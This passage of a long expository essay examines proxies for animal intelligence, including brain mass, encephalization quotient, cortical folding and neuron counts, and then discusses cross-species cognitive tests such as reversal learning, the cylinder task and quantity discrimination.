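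Nobody yet knows why the relationship is curved. Venditti and colleagues tested two possible explanations, the efficiency of the brain's wiring (in 104 species) and the body's resting energy use (in 572), but the curve remained in both cases. The 2025 study traced the curve to differences within species. Among 376 vertebrates, heavier individuals had larger brains than lighter ones of their own species, but this effect was weaker in large-bodied species, and the reason for that is also unknown. An expected brain mass is therefore a good description of what mammals of a given size tend to have, but it doesn't show how much of that brain the body needs.

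### Which measure predicts performance

None of these measures clearly matches how well animals do on tests, which makes it harder to choose between them. In *Comparative Tests of Primate Cognition*, Deaner, Nunn and van Schaik (2000) found that results depended on how studies corrected for size. Early studies had suggested that primates evolved their intelligence to deal with problems such as finding food, while later ones pointed to the demands of social life, but the two sets of studies had used different corrections. The researchers found no good reason to prefer any of the methods they examined.

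In their 2007 paper *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability*, Robert Deaner and colleagues compared how well eight measures of brain size predicted general cognitive ability in non-human primates. They had found earlier that some primate species consistently outperform others across a broad range of cognitive tasks, and they used this to give each species a score for general ability. The size of the whole brain and the size of the whole neocortex, both simple measures, predicted the scores well, which surprised the researchers, according to Grand Valley State University. Whole-brain size was a better predictor than Jerison's measure, the encephalization quotient.

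In the formula, the best exponent for primates was 0. That would make the human lead over the mouse 3,375 to 1, but the result may not hold outside primates, and mice are not primates. Willemet suggests that the opposite could be true of cats. A tiger has a much larger brain than a wildcat but does not seem to behave in a much more complex way, so most of the extra tissue may serve its larger body and senses. This is only an impression, since nobody had given the two species comparable tests. If it is right, the best exponent for cats is well above 0, and there is no obvious way to choose an exponent for comparing a primate with a rodent.

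### The case for correcting for body size

The best reason to make some correction for body mass is that larger bodies need more brain tissue to run them. Larger organs need more nerve fibres, and the spinal cord grows with the body. Willemet criticises EQ but accepts that a shrew's motor cortex might have too few neurons to control an elephant-sized body. Magielse and colleagues note that elephants and whales devote more brain tissue than humans do to bodily functions. Anyone who uses brain mass alone counts all this tissue as if it contributed to intelligence.

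Correcting for body size is also meant to solve a statistical problem. Body size accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation in brain size among primates, according to *Whatever you want*, a study of inconsistent findings about primate brains. Species with large brains therefore nearly always have large bodies, and a link between brain mass and test scores could come from something else about being large. Relative brain size has some evidence of its own. Birds and mammals with large brains for their bodies are more likely to survive when people introduce them to new places. Willemet replies that boldness and other aspects of temperament also affect survival there, and that the studies of such introductions often mix groups whose brains are not comparable.

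The more basic reply is that the slope of the graph is the wrong correction, even if some correction is needed. The slope reflects every reason why large animals have large brains, including any tendency for them to evolve more tissue for thinking. In an invented example, a 1-kilogram monkey has a 20-gram brain, with 10 grams for running its body and 10 for thinking. A 100-kilogram ape has a 400-gram brain, with 50 grams for running its body and 350 for thinking. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.65, very close to Jerison's 2/3. Both animals are on the line, so each has exactly the brain mass expected for its size, even though the ape has 35 times as much tissue for thinking. The right slope would be the one for the tissue that runs the body, which grows only fivefold here, giving a slope of 0.35.

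Nobody can weigh the two kinds of tissue separately in real animals, but it may be possible to find animals that differ in body size and not in intelligence. In *A Farewell to the Encephalization Quotient*, van Schaik, Triki and colleagues (2021) looked for what they call the slope of cognitive equivalence, the slope of the line joining animals with the same body plan but different body sizes. Researchers had once tried to find it by comparing individuals of one species, but gave up because errors in the estimates made the slopes too low by an unknown amount. For instance, an individual may be heavy because it has just eaten or is carrying fat, which flattens the line. Van Schaik and colleagues reduced the problem by using averages. They took primate species in which one sex is much larger than the other and drew a line from the average adult female to the average adult male.

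The best estimate of the slope was about 0.27, which means that an animal ten times as heavy would need a brain only 1.9 times as heavy to be equally intelligent, compared with 4.6 times under Jerison's formula. Brain size corrected this way also matched the results of cognitive studies better than EQ did. Van Schaik and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using EQ for primates, and presumably for mammals and birds in general. The method assumes that males and females of a species are about equally intelligent and that the amount of brain tissue their bodies need depends only on body size. Both assumptions are plausible, and much easier to defend than the assumption that all the brain tissue expected for an animal's size serves its body.

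EQ still has practical advantages. Researchers can quickly estimate brain volume from a museum skull, as *Brains vs Brawn* points out in a study of horned and antlered animals, so they can include many species they could never test. *Digitized endocasts and brains* still uses Jerison's equation for fossils, though it notes that newer equations exist. These are good reasons to measure relative brain size, but they don't make it a measure of intelligence.

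With an exponent of 0.27, the human lead over the mouse is about 380 to 1. That may be the most defensible of the figures based on mass, but it applies an exponent measured in primates to a 20-gram animal. Baker and colleagues found an average exponent within species of 0.41, with higher values in smaller animals, and 0.41 would reduce the lead to about 120 to 1. Both ratios compare brain mass after adjusting for body mass. They would fairly compare thinking tissue only if a gram of mouse brain could do as much as a gram of human brain, and the two differ in the number and arrangement of their neurons.

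## Cortical folding and the number of neurons

A mouse's cortex is smooth and a human's is deeply folded, a difference that once seemed to be a sign of intelligence. The gyrification index (GI) measures this folding. A researcher traces two outlines of the cortex on a slice through the brain. The first follows the surface down into every groove and back out, while the second passes straight over the grooves, like cling film. The index is the length of the first outline divided by the length of the second, so a perfectly smooth brain scores 1. If the outlines measure 30 and 12 centimetres, the index is 2.5, and 60 per cent of the cortex on that slice is hidden in the folds.

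A single slice can miss a fold, so researchers usually measure slices from across the whole brain. In *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013) cut mouse hemispheres into 1-millimetre slices and those of larger animals into 2-millimetre slices. On a scan of each slice, they traced one outline that followed the folds of the cortex and one that skipped over them. They used these outlines to estimate the total and exposed surface areas, then divided the total area by the exposed area. The ratio was 1.02 for the mouse, 1.30 for the capybara (the largest living rodent) and 1.92 for the baboon.

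*The elephant brain in numbers* reports a gyrification index (GI) of 4.18 for an African elephant. This is about twice the human figure, according to Alzforum's *The Cerebral Cortex Folds Like Paper*, so humans are somewhere above 2. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* gives 1.89 for the pig and 2.02 for the springbok, a small antelope. Sheep belong to the same order as both, and McBride and Morton (2018), in *Indices of comparative cognition*, rank them third for folding among 11 species, behind humans and horses but ahead of gorillas. Whales and dolphins have the most folded brains, while the manatee, a large plant-eating sea mammal, has an unusually smooth brain for its size. If GI measured intelligence, dolphins and elephants would be far more intelligent than people.

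### Why the cortex folds

A brain's volume grows faster than its outer surface, and in brains larger than 3 or 4 cubic centimetres the cortex grows almost entirely by spreading sideways, according to *Evolution of the human brain*. Folding fits the extra cortex into the same skull. Many anatomists assumed that a square millimetre of cortex has the same number of neurons beneath it in every mammal, and therefore that more folding would mean more neurons.

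Later counts contradicted that assumption. Each square millimetre of cortical surface covers about 46,000 neurons in mice, 80,000 in humans, 123,000 in squirrel monkeys and fewer than 11,000 in elephants. The kudu, a large antelope, and the pig-tailed macaque both have about 400 million neurons in one hemisphere of the cortex. But the kudu's cortex has more than twice the area, and its GI is 2.01, compared with 1.65 for the macaque.

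Bruno Mota and Suzana Herculano-Houzel proposed a different explanation in *Cortical folding scales universally with surface area and thickness* (2015). In their physical model, the growing cortex settles into the shape that takes the least energy, given how its nerve fibres stretch. Crumpled paper behaves in a similar way: a large sheet folds more than a small one, and thick paper folds less than thin. Wang, Leiberg and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-evolutionary evidence for a universal fractal primate brain shape*, write the resulting formula as

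total area × √thickness = k × (exposed area)^(5/4)

where k is nearly the same number in all species. GI is total area divided by exposed area, so the formula can be rearranged:

GI = k^(4/5) × (total area / thickness²)^(1/5)

Doubling the area of the cortex raises the folding index by about 15 per cent, and doubling its thickness lowers it by about 24 per cent. The formula does not include the number of neurons.

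Ventura-Antunes and her colleagues found, for example, that the capybara and the squirrel monkey have similar areas of cortex, about 6,000 and 5,300 square millimetres per hemisphere. The capybara's cortex is twice as thick and less folded, with a GI of 1.30 against 1.57. The formula also gives an area below which a cortex of a given thickness stays smooth. If k is 0.228, the value Wang and colleagues found in primates, that area is about 210 square millimetres for a cortex as thick as a mouse's. The mouse's cortex is smooth because its area is below this threshold, at 148 square millimetres per hemisphere.

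Mota and Herculano-Houzel tested the formula on 62 species and found that it fitted well (Medical Xpress, 2015). Lewitus, Kelava and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Cortical folding scales universally with surface area and thickness”*, objected that the data came from 40 years of studies using different methods. They reanalysed 57 of the species and found two groups, divided at a GI of 1.5, rather than the model's single trend. They also pointed to experiments in which the distribution of the cells that produce neurons predicted where folds would form. De Lussanet de la Sablonière (2016), in another comment on the paper, argued that a simpler relation, using GI and the proportion of grey matter, fits the data better.

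The formula seems to be only approximate. With k at 0.228, it gives the elephant a GI of about 2.5, far below the measured 4.18. But a better theory of folding would not necessarily make GI a better proxy. If Mota and Herculano-Houzel are right, GI adds no information once the area and thickness of the cortex are known. Lewitus and colleagues propose that the production of neurons shapes the folds. In that case GI may be an indirect guide to the number of neurons, but researchers can count those directly.

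People with lissencephaly, a disorder in which the brain forms few folds or none, usually have severe intellectual disabilities. Mutations that stop young neurons from reaching their proper places cause the disorder. The misplaced neurons could explain both the smooth surface and the disabilities, so lissencephaly doesn't show that normal intelligence requires folds.

### Counting neurons

Nobody can count billions of neurons one by one, and a few slices may not represent a whole brain, because neurons are much denser in some parts than in others. The isotropic fractionator, a method Herculano-Houzel developed with Roberto Lent, avoids this problem by turning brain tissue into a uniform liquid. As Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues describe in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (2017), a researcher grinds a piece of brain in detergent, which breaks up the cells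 but leaves their nuclei whole. A dye makes the nuclei glow, and shaking the liquid spreads them evenly. The researcher then counts the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope and multiplies their concentration by the total volume.

Suppose a ten-thousandth of a millilitre of the liquid contains 100 nuclei, and there are 50 millilitres in total. The piece of brain then had 50 million cells. To count the neurons, the researcher adds an antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and checks at least 500 nuclei. If 40 per cent of them carry the antibody, the piece had 20 million neurons. Repeated samples usually differ by less than 10 per cent, which is a small error when the number of neurons differs between species by factors of hundreds.

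The method has also helped researchers show why brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons. In most groups of mammals, species with more cortical neurons also have larger ones, with thicker fibres, so the neurons are further apart. In primates, neurons are hardly any larger in species that have more of them. Ventura-Antunes and her colleagues found that a tenfold increase in cortical neurons between species comes with about a 45-fold increase in cortical volume in rodents, but only about a ninefold increase in primates. The capybara has more than twice as much cortical grey matter as the squirrel monkey, but less than a quarter as many cortical neurons.

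Primates therefore kept much of the neuron density that other mammals lost as their brains grew, rather than evolving unusually dense brains. A milligram of cortical grey matter has about 122,000 neurons in a mouse, 21,000 in a human and 3,700 in an elephant. The brown bear is an extreme case. Its cortex weighs nine times as much as a cat's but has about the same number of neurons, 250 million. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues suspect that large carnivores can't get enough energy from hunting to support more neurons.

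The table gives the counts for the human, the mouse and three animals with larger brains than ours.

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 75 million | 14 million |
| Human | 86 billion (perhaps 61 to 99 billion) | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 57 billion | 3.2 or 12.8 billion |
| Pilot whale | no figure | 37 billion, or about 3 billion predicted |

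The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human but only a third as many in its cortex. About 97.5 per cent of its neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together was the best guide to cognitive ability, but by that measure elephants rank far above humans. The study that counted the elephant's neurons suggests that the number in the cortex alone is a better guide.

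There is a good reason to count only neurons in the cortex. The elephant's extra neurons are in the cerebellum, and they may process signals from the trunk or the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate. But the cerebellum also contributes to thinking in humans, so leaving it out altogether is hard to justify. The choice of the cortex would be more convincing if researchers had made it before they knew how many neurons an elephant has.

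### The whale counts

The pilot whale, a large dolphin, is the most serious challenge to the idea that the number of cortical neurons explains intelligence. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that it has 37.2 billion neurons in its neocortex, about twice as many as a human. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons cannot explain humans' greater cognitive abilities, at least compared with whales and dolphins.

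Researchers used stereology, which leaves the tissue intact, to estimate the number of neurons in the neocortex of ten whales killed in a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They cut one hemisphere from each whale into slabs and picked small pieces at regular intervals from a random starting point. They then counted the neurons in a known volume of each piece and multiplied the density by the volume of the whole neocortex. They counted an average of 198 neurons per whale, and their estimates of the total ranged from 29 to 46 billion.

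Herculano-Houzel's group suspected that this sample was too small. From their counts in pigs, antelopes and other relatives of whales, they had predicted about 3 billion cortical neurons for the pilot whale. They could test the method on the minke whale because Eriksen and Pakkenberg (2007), in *Total neocortical cell number in the mysticete brain*, had used stereology to estimate 12.8 billion neurons in its neocortex. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, divided the cortex of half a minke brain into 148 blocks and counted the neurons in all of them with the isotropic fractionator. Doubling the result gave 3.2 billion neurons, close to the 3.4 billion they expected for a non-primate cortex of that mass.

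This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the earlier minke count was too high. The new count comes from one animal, whereas the old one averaged five, as the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2026) points out. Individual variation is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, but a problem with one specimen might. A small sample of neurons doesn't by itself explain such a large error either, because if the 198 neurons counted in each pilot whale came from properly random places, chance would put the estimate off by only about 7 per cent. Something would have to be wrong with how the team chose the places or recognised the neurons, and nobody has shown what it was.

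The pilot whale's count would also need a bigger correction than the minke's. If it is four times too high, like the minke's, the pilot whale has about 9 billion cortical neurons, slightly more than a gorilla and fewer than a human. The count would have to be 12 times too high for the true number to match the predicted 3 billion. Pilot whales and minkes belong to different branches of the whale family, and some independent evidence suggests that dolphins have densely packed neurons. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* reports about 21,000 neurons per cubic millimetre in the common dolphin, compared with 31,000 in Mortensen's pilot whales and roughly 2,400 in the minke recount. But the common dolphin has a much smaller brain than a pilot whale, so its neurons would probably be denser anyway.

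The obvious next step would be to count the neurons in a pilot whale's brain with the isotropic fractionator. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues accept that the high whale counts, if correct, would refute the hypothesis. Others would keep it by adding variables. Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence*, a popular defence of cortical neuron counts, quotes a review by Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth that combines the number of neurons with how closely they are packed and how fast signals travel between them. Whales do badly on both added variables. These may well matter, but if their weights are chosen to put whales below humans, the resulting ranking is not evidence that whales are less intelligent.

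Alternatively, the count may be right and pilot whales may have abilities that nobody has tested. There is little behavioural evidence to rule this out, because an animal 5 metres long that hunts squid in deep water is hard to test in a laboratory.

### Birds

The pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex, has no folds, and its neurons form clusters rather than the six layers of the neocortex. These neurons are also very small and tightly packed, probably because a heavy brain makes flying harder. A grey parrot's brain has about as many neurons as an owl monkey's but weighs little more than half as much.

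In *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, examined whether this different layout matters. It paired each of two birds with a monkey that has about the same number of neurons in its whole brain. The blue-and-yellow macaw and the squirrel monkey each have just over 3 billion, and the grey parrot and the owl monkey each have about half as many. If layout made a big difference, both birds should seem cleverer than both monkeys, or the other way round.

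There were too few comparable laboratory tests, so the researchers collected reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild. They summarised the reports under four headings (tool use, navigation and shelter, social life, and care of young) and, where possible, removed details that would identify an animal as a bird or a monkey. Members of the public recruited online rated the "cognitive complexity" of each behaviour, and then how much evidence each heading gave about intelligence. The main analysis used ratings from the 77 people who had understood the instructions.

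The participants considered tool use the best evidence. The macaw and the squirrel monkey had almost the same score for tool use, more than three and a half points above the other two animals. Results under the other headings were mixed; for example, both birds did better than the owl monkey on social life but worse on navigation. When the researchers weighted the scores by importance, the two animals with more neurons scored higher, and neither birds nor monkeys had a consistent advantage.

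These results depend heavily on the tool-use scores. The researchers found no reports of tool use in wild grey parrots or owl monkeys, and treated this as evidence that they do not use tools. But both animals are wary of new objects, there are few studies of either in the wild, and grey parrots do use tools in captivity. AI Impacts calls the method noisy and unvalidated. Its main support comes from studies in which people judged their own species. After watching a short video of a stranger reading aloud, they could guess that person's intelligence slightly better than chance.

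The survey also matched species by the number of neurons in the whole brain, which is a problem because most of a bird's neurons are in the pallium, whereas most of a monkey's are in the cerebellum. The owl monkey has about 400 million cortical neurons, and the grey parrot must have at least 800 million in its pallium. If those are the neurons that matter, the parrot should have clearly outperformed the owl monkey, but it did not. The survey is weak evidence that a brain without folds or layers can support complex behaviour, and weaker evidence about which neurons to count.

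### Four proxies and one learning task

McBride and Morton compared the number of cortical neurons with three other proxies, using results from a single task. They wanted to know whether sheep would be useful for studying human brain diseases. In the task, an animal sees two pictures and gets food for choosing one of them. Once it reliably chooses that picture, the researchers move the reward to the other one, and the animal has to stop following the old rule.

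Their reversal index is the number of trials needed after the swap, divided by the number needed before it and multiplied by the total number of trials. Lower scores are better. Mice took 150 trials to learn the first rule and 240 to learn the second, so their score is (240 / 150) × 390 = 624. Humans took 18 and 19, for a score of 39. The researchers tested sheep themselves and took results for ten other kinds of animal from earlier studies.

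They then calculated r² for each proxy. This is the share of the variation in the reversal index that a straight-line relationship with the proxy accounts for.

| Proxy | r² | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cortical neurons | 0.66 | 0.0075 |
| Encephalization quotient | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Brain volume | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Gyrification index | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if there were really none. Folding did worst, with a p-value of almost 0.25, and cortical neurons did best. But the researchers left birds out of the cortical-neuron comparison because they had no cortical counts for them, so the four results do not all come from the same set of animals.

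Gorillas came first in the ranking, well ahead of humans, who have twice as many cortical neurons. Sheep came third and rhesus monkeys eighth. Some of these surprising results may be due to small samples and differences between the tasks. McBride and Morton wanted at least ten animals per species, but the results came from five gorillas, eight humans and three marmosets. Horses had to tell black from white, rats had to tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones, and several other species had to tell random objects apart.

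The ranking also depends on the formula. An older version of the reversal index divides the trials after the swap by the trials before it. On the same data, it would move rhesus monkeys from eighth place to second and put mice ahead of pigs, marmosets and rats. Neither formula is obviously right. The newer version gives better scores for fast learning in general, while the older one measures only how much a rule change slows learning.

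Body size could explain part of the link between neuron counts and intelligence, as it could for brain mass, because neuron numbers rise with body mass in birds and mammals. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* makes this point and also cites studies of small-brained fish that match birds and mammals in some abilities. The number of cortical neurons may still be the best of the four proxies, but a study of about ten species, each tested differently, can't establish that.

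Even a perfect correlation would not show how far apart humans and mice are. McBride and Morton used the logarithm of the number of neurons, so an increase from 10 to 20 million counts as much as one from 8 to 16 billion. Humans have about 1,200 times as many cortical neurons as mice, but their reversal index is 16 times better on the newer formula and only 1.5 times better on the older one.

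## Tests given to many species

Researchers can check proxies such as neuron counts only against animals' performance on tests, so the tests have to be fair to every species. Contextual variables, such as poor eyesight or too little training, can make an animal fail a test it is intelligent enough to pass.

In 1984 Pico and Davis tested mice in an enclosed maze with several arms, and the mice showed no sign of remembering places. The researchers then turned off the overhead lights and removed the doors, the covers over the arms and some extra cues at the ends. The mice now showed excellent spatial memory. Macphail, who recounts the experiment, thinks factors such as fear of enclosed spaces explain results of this kind. Researchers who ran only the first version would have wrongly concluded that mice lack spatial memory.

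### Varying the conditions

Bitterman proposed a remedy called systematic variation. If goldfish fail a problem that rats solve for food, the fish may not have been hungry enough. Researchers cannot make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, because there is no common measure of hunger, but they can test the fish at several levels of hunger. If the fish fail every time, while rats succeed across a wide range of hunger, then hunger is probably not the reason. The researchers then vary the lighting, the type of reward and the movement required in the same way, until a difference in intelligence is the only plausible explanation left.

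This method can rule out only the conditions that somebody has thought of varying. Every new condition also means running the experiment again, which is slow, so few researchers have used the method. Most have assumed that reasonable changes to the conditions would not affect the result.

One of Bitterman's own conclusions shows how risky that is. In 1942 Crespi trained rats to run down an alley for 256 food pellets, then cut the reward to 16. The rats slowed to below the speed of rats that had only ever received 16. In 1967 Lowes and Bitterman cut the reward for goldfish from 40 worms to 4, and the fish kept swimming as fast as before. Bitterman inferred that rats expect a particular reward but fish expect nothing. On this view, a fish can learn to respond to a stimulus but cannot learn that one stimulus goes with another.

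Later results undermined this conclusion. Rats running down an alley for sugar solution do not slow down in the same way when the researcher weakens it. In 1984 Bitterman himself reported that goldfish can connect two stimuli. The fish first got food for nosing at targets that showed, for example, a horizontal line on red or a vertical line on green. Next they learned that only one of the colours brought food. When they had to choose between the lines alone, they learned faster if the correct line was the one that had appeared with the rewarded colour. The goldfish that kept swimming may still differ from rats, but not in the way Bitterman had thought.

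### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail surveyed the experiments on vertebrates in a 1982 book and concluded that none had shown a difference in intelligence between any two non-human species. A null hypothesis is the assumption of no difference that researchers keep until evidence refutes it, and Macphail's argument for adopting one here has three premises:

1. A difference in performance is evidence of a difference in intelligence only if contextual variables cannot explain it.
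2. For every difference reported so far, contextual variables might explain it, or a later experiment has found the ability in the species that seemed to lack it.
3. When a long search has found no difference, researchers should provisionally accept that there is none.

He concludes that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in amount. Two species would differ in kind if one had a mental mechanism that the other lacked, and in amount if both had the mechanism but one used it more efficiently, for instance by learning faster or reaching a higher final score.

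If Macphail is right, mice and goldfish are as intelligent as chimpanzees. He suggests this might be because every animal lives in a world of causes and effects, and benefits from learning which events follow which. All vertebrates may therefore share the same ability to form associations, and use it to solve most of their problems. They would still behave very differently, because their senses and bodies determine which events they notice and how they can respond.

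Macphail exempts humans from the hypothesis. When one critic suggested including them, he replied that contextual variables could not reasonably explain the gap between humans and other vertebrates, and asked which of these variables a researcher should change to teach a dolphin differential calculus. He thinks humans have the same basic intelligence as other vertebrates, plus an inborn capacity for language that helps them solve all kinds of problems. Apes in language-training projects had learned many symbols, but he was not convinced that any had learned grammar.

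On this account, nothing lies between mice and humans on a scale of intelligence, and humans differ by having something that mice lack entirely. It would then make little sense to ask how many times more intelligent humans are. The psychologist Rita Anderson objected that people usually assume, rather than test, that humans solve problems better because of language. Michael Corballis, in a later collection of papers on Macphail, argued that language combines several abilities, many of which other animals have to some degree. If so, the human advantage may come partly from having more of the same abilities.

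### Can the hypothesis be tested?

Macphail's critics objected most to the third premise. Juan Delius, who studied pigeons, compared it to the tobacco companies' argument that cigarettes do not affect health because nobody has proved that they do. The physiologist Horace Barlow added that without a unit of intelligence, nobody can say that the differences in amount are zero.

Macphail conceded that there was far too little evidence to adopt the hypothesis with confidence. But he denied that he was explaining every difference away with an unknown variable, because in most cases a later experiment had made the reported difference disappear. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the next reported difference, but, as Delius rightly insisted, it doesn't show that all vertebrates are equally intelligent.

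The published evidence may also be biased. Macphail would accept a difference between species only if one repeatedly failed a task, but the psychologist Roger Thomas pointed out that journals are reluctant to publish failures. Thomas had given rats 300 problems, with five trials each, in which they had to choose the odd item out. The rats did better than chance on the second trial of a problem, so they could evidently tell the items apart and wanted the reward. But they never beat chance on the first trial, which suggests that they learned each answer separately and never grasped the rule. A journal rejected the study, and the editor and a reviewer both mentioned its negative results. Macphail replied that the rats may have found the individual items more noticeable than their oddness. He suggested giving only one trial with each set of items, so that rats could succeed only by using the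 rule.

Other critics pointed to learning sets. In these experiments an animal solves a long series of problems, each with two new objects, one of which hides food. The animal can only guess on the first trial, but the result shows which object hides the food, so an animal that understands how the problems work should get the second trial right. Species improve with practice at different rates, and researchers once ranked them by these rates. They also ranked species using reversal learning, the kind of task McBride and Morton gave to sheep.

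Macphail answered that contextual variables had affected the results in every such case. In 1966, for example, Gonzalez and colleagues trained pigeons to choose between red and green lights, then repeatedly swapped the correct colour. Some pigeons pecked at lit keys, while others chose between lit food trays. The two groups did about equally well before the first swap, but the pigeons using trays made far fewer errors over the swaps that followed. A change of equipment can alter how well a species copes with such swaps, even if it hardly affects simpler learning. That result weakens Thomas's argument that if an animal passes one task and fails a harder one with the same equipment and reward, it must have failed because the second task demanded more intelligence.

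The papers in the later collection, published in 2020 and 2021, mostly agreed with Macphail that vertebrates do not differ in kind, but most rejected the claim that they do not differ in amount. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, suggest that species differ mainly in how much researchers have to adjust the conditions before the animals succeed. The amount of adjustment could be measured, but it would depend on the original version of the task. A test designed for monkeys will probably need more adjustment for pigeons than for apes.

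*Arthropod Intelligence?* cites a finding that primates, but not pigeons, learn to sort pictures faster when the rule depends on a single feature and the others can be ignored. Poor eyesight or weak motivation is a less likely explanation here, because either would probably slow an animal down whether the rule used one feature or several. The finding is decent evidence that some vertebrates differ in how they learn, but it doesn't rank species in general.

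### Thirty-six species and two tasks

*The evolution of self-control* (2014), by Evan MacLean and colleagues, reports the largest attempt to give many species the same tests. They tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at either end. The researchers then replace the tube with a transparent one. The animal passes a trial if it still reaches in at an end, and fails if it reaches straight for the food and bumps into the wall.

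In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food under cup A, at one end of a row of three. The researchers then move the food to the cup at the other end while the animal watches. The animal passes if it goes to the new cup. *Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014) reports that the squirrels and gerbils, the animals in the study most like mice, tended to go back to the old cup.

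Across all the species, whole-brain volume predicted success best, and brain size relative to body mass had no significant effect. This fits what Deaner and colleagues found in primates in 2007. But 23 of the 36 species were primates and only seven were birds. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues therefore gave the cylinder task to three species in the crow family, with ten trials for each bird (*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, 2016). The table combines their results with some from the 36-species study.

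| Animal | Correct on the cylinder task | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 96% | 67 |
| Coyote | 95% | 85 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 |
| Grey wolf | 77% | 127 |

Jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, whose brains are 94 times as large. Brain volume did predict success among the ten bird species tested in the two studies, so it may be a fair guide within a group of related animals but a poor one between groups. Kabadayi and colleagues suggest that the number of neurons might explain the results better, since a small brain can contain many neurons.

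Ravens and chimpanzees both got full marks, so the table doesn't show whether they have equal self-control. A harder task might have separated them. The lower scores are also hard to interpret. An animal that has never met glass or clear plastic may bump into the tube because it doesn't know what a transparent wall is. The crows, ravens and jackdaws had all seen transparent surfaces before. Four of the seven bird species in the original study improved over their ten trials, which suggests they were still learning about the tube. According to *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, cats match apes and crows, and the size of the apparatus matters rather than brain size.

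It is also unclear whether the cylinder task measures self-control. Psychologists usually define self-control as giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, but an animal at the cylinder only has to hold back a useless movement. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, argues that the results therefore provide no insight into how self-control evolved. Parrots, for example, will wait longer than most animals for a better reward but do badly on the cylinder task. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises the possibility that the task is at fault.

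The A-not-B results are weaker still. Each animal had only one test trial, so a random choice among the three cups would succeed a third of the time. Nine species did not take the test. The researchers also counted a search under the middle cup as a failure of self-control, although the animals had no habit of looking there. *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis, found that monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance. It concludes that other animals lack this kind of self-control, but its average for birds comes from only three species, far too few to support that conclusion.

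Human babies often fail the A-not-B task too, and some pass if researchers stand them up or attach weights to their arms. Barton and Barrett, in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, take this as evidence against trying to isolate intelligence by removing contextual variables. In their view, sensing and moving are part of how an animal thinks, so there is no separate intelligence to compare. The babies' results do show that posture can affect performance on what looks like a purely mental test. But adjusting the conditions is still worthwhile, because a mouse that fails in a bright maze and succeeds in a dark one has shown that it can remember places.

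### An ability with a unit

One ability can be measured in the same unit in many species. When animals compare two quantities, such as piles of food, their accuracy depends mostly on the ratio between them. A standard model assumes that an animal's impression of n items varies from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of

w × n

where w, the Weber fraction, measures how imprecise the animal is. If w is 0.2, its impression of 10 items typically varies by about 2, and its impression of 20 items by about 4. An animal with a w of 0.1 is twice as precise, and here "twice" has a definite meaning.

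Bryer, Koopman and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, estimated w for 33 species of birds and mammals from data on 672 animals in 49 studies. Their model allowed for differences between tasks and for how closely the species are related. The best predictors of precision were the density of neurons in the cortex and a measure of general cognitive ability. However, neuron counts had been measured in only 12 of the species, and the general cognitive scores covered only ten groups of primates.

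Even a measure with a proper unit depends on how animals are tested. Honeybees, which were not among the 33 species, could barely tell 4 items from 8 when researchers only rewarded correct choices. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent when the researchers also punished wrong choices. Precision in judging quantities is also only one ability, so a scale of intelligence would still need a weight for it.

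### People and other primates

Monkeys and humans can both take a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which doctors use to detect damage to the front of the brain. In *Comparing rapid rule-learning strategies in humans and monkeys* (2023), Goudar, Kim and colleagues showed both species four objects at a time, each with its own colour, shape and pattern. One feature, such as red, was correct, and the subjects had to discover it by trial and error. Once they had, the correct feature changed without warning.

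Humans needed about 6 trials to find a new rule and trained macaques about 28, or 21 after a correction for the different standards used to judge when each species had learned it. Both species used similar strategies, but the monkeys kept to the old rule longer, made more random choices and learned less from their mistakes. The conditions differed, since the monkeys worked for food while the humans saw the word "CORRECT" on a screen.

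The number of trials measures how quickly a player finds the rule, and a very simple method can be quick. In the same study, a simulated player that kept choosing a feature while it won and switched when it lost needed about 13 trials. That was fewer than the monkeys needed, but nobody would call this player more intelligent than a monkey. The results therefore don't show that humans are three or four times as intelligent as macaques at this task.

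A single task also can't show whether humans are ahead in general or only in some areas. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a battery of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and understanding cause and effect. The social tests involved copying a solution, communicating, and working out what another individual was looking at or trying to do.

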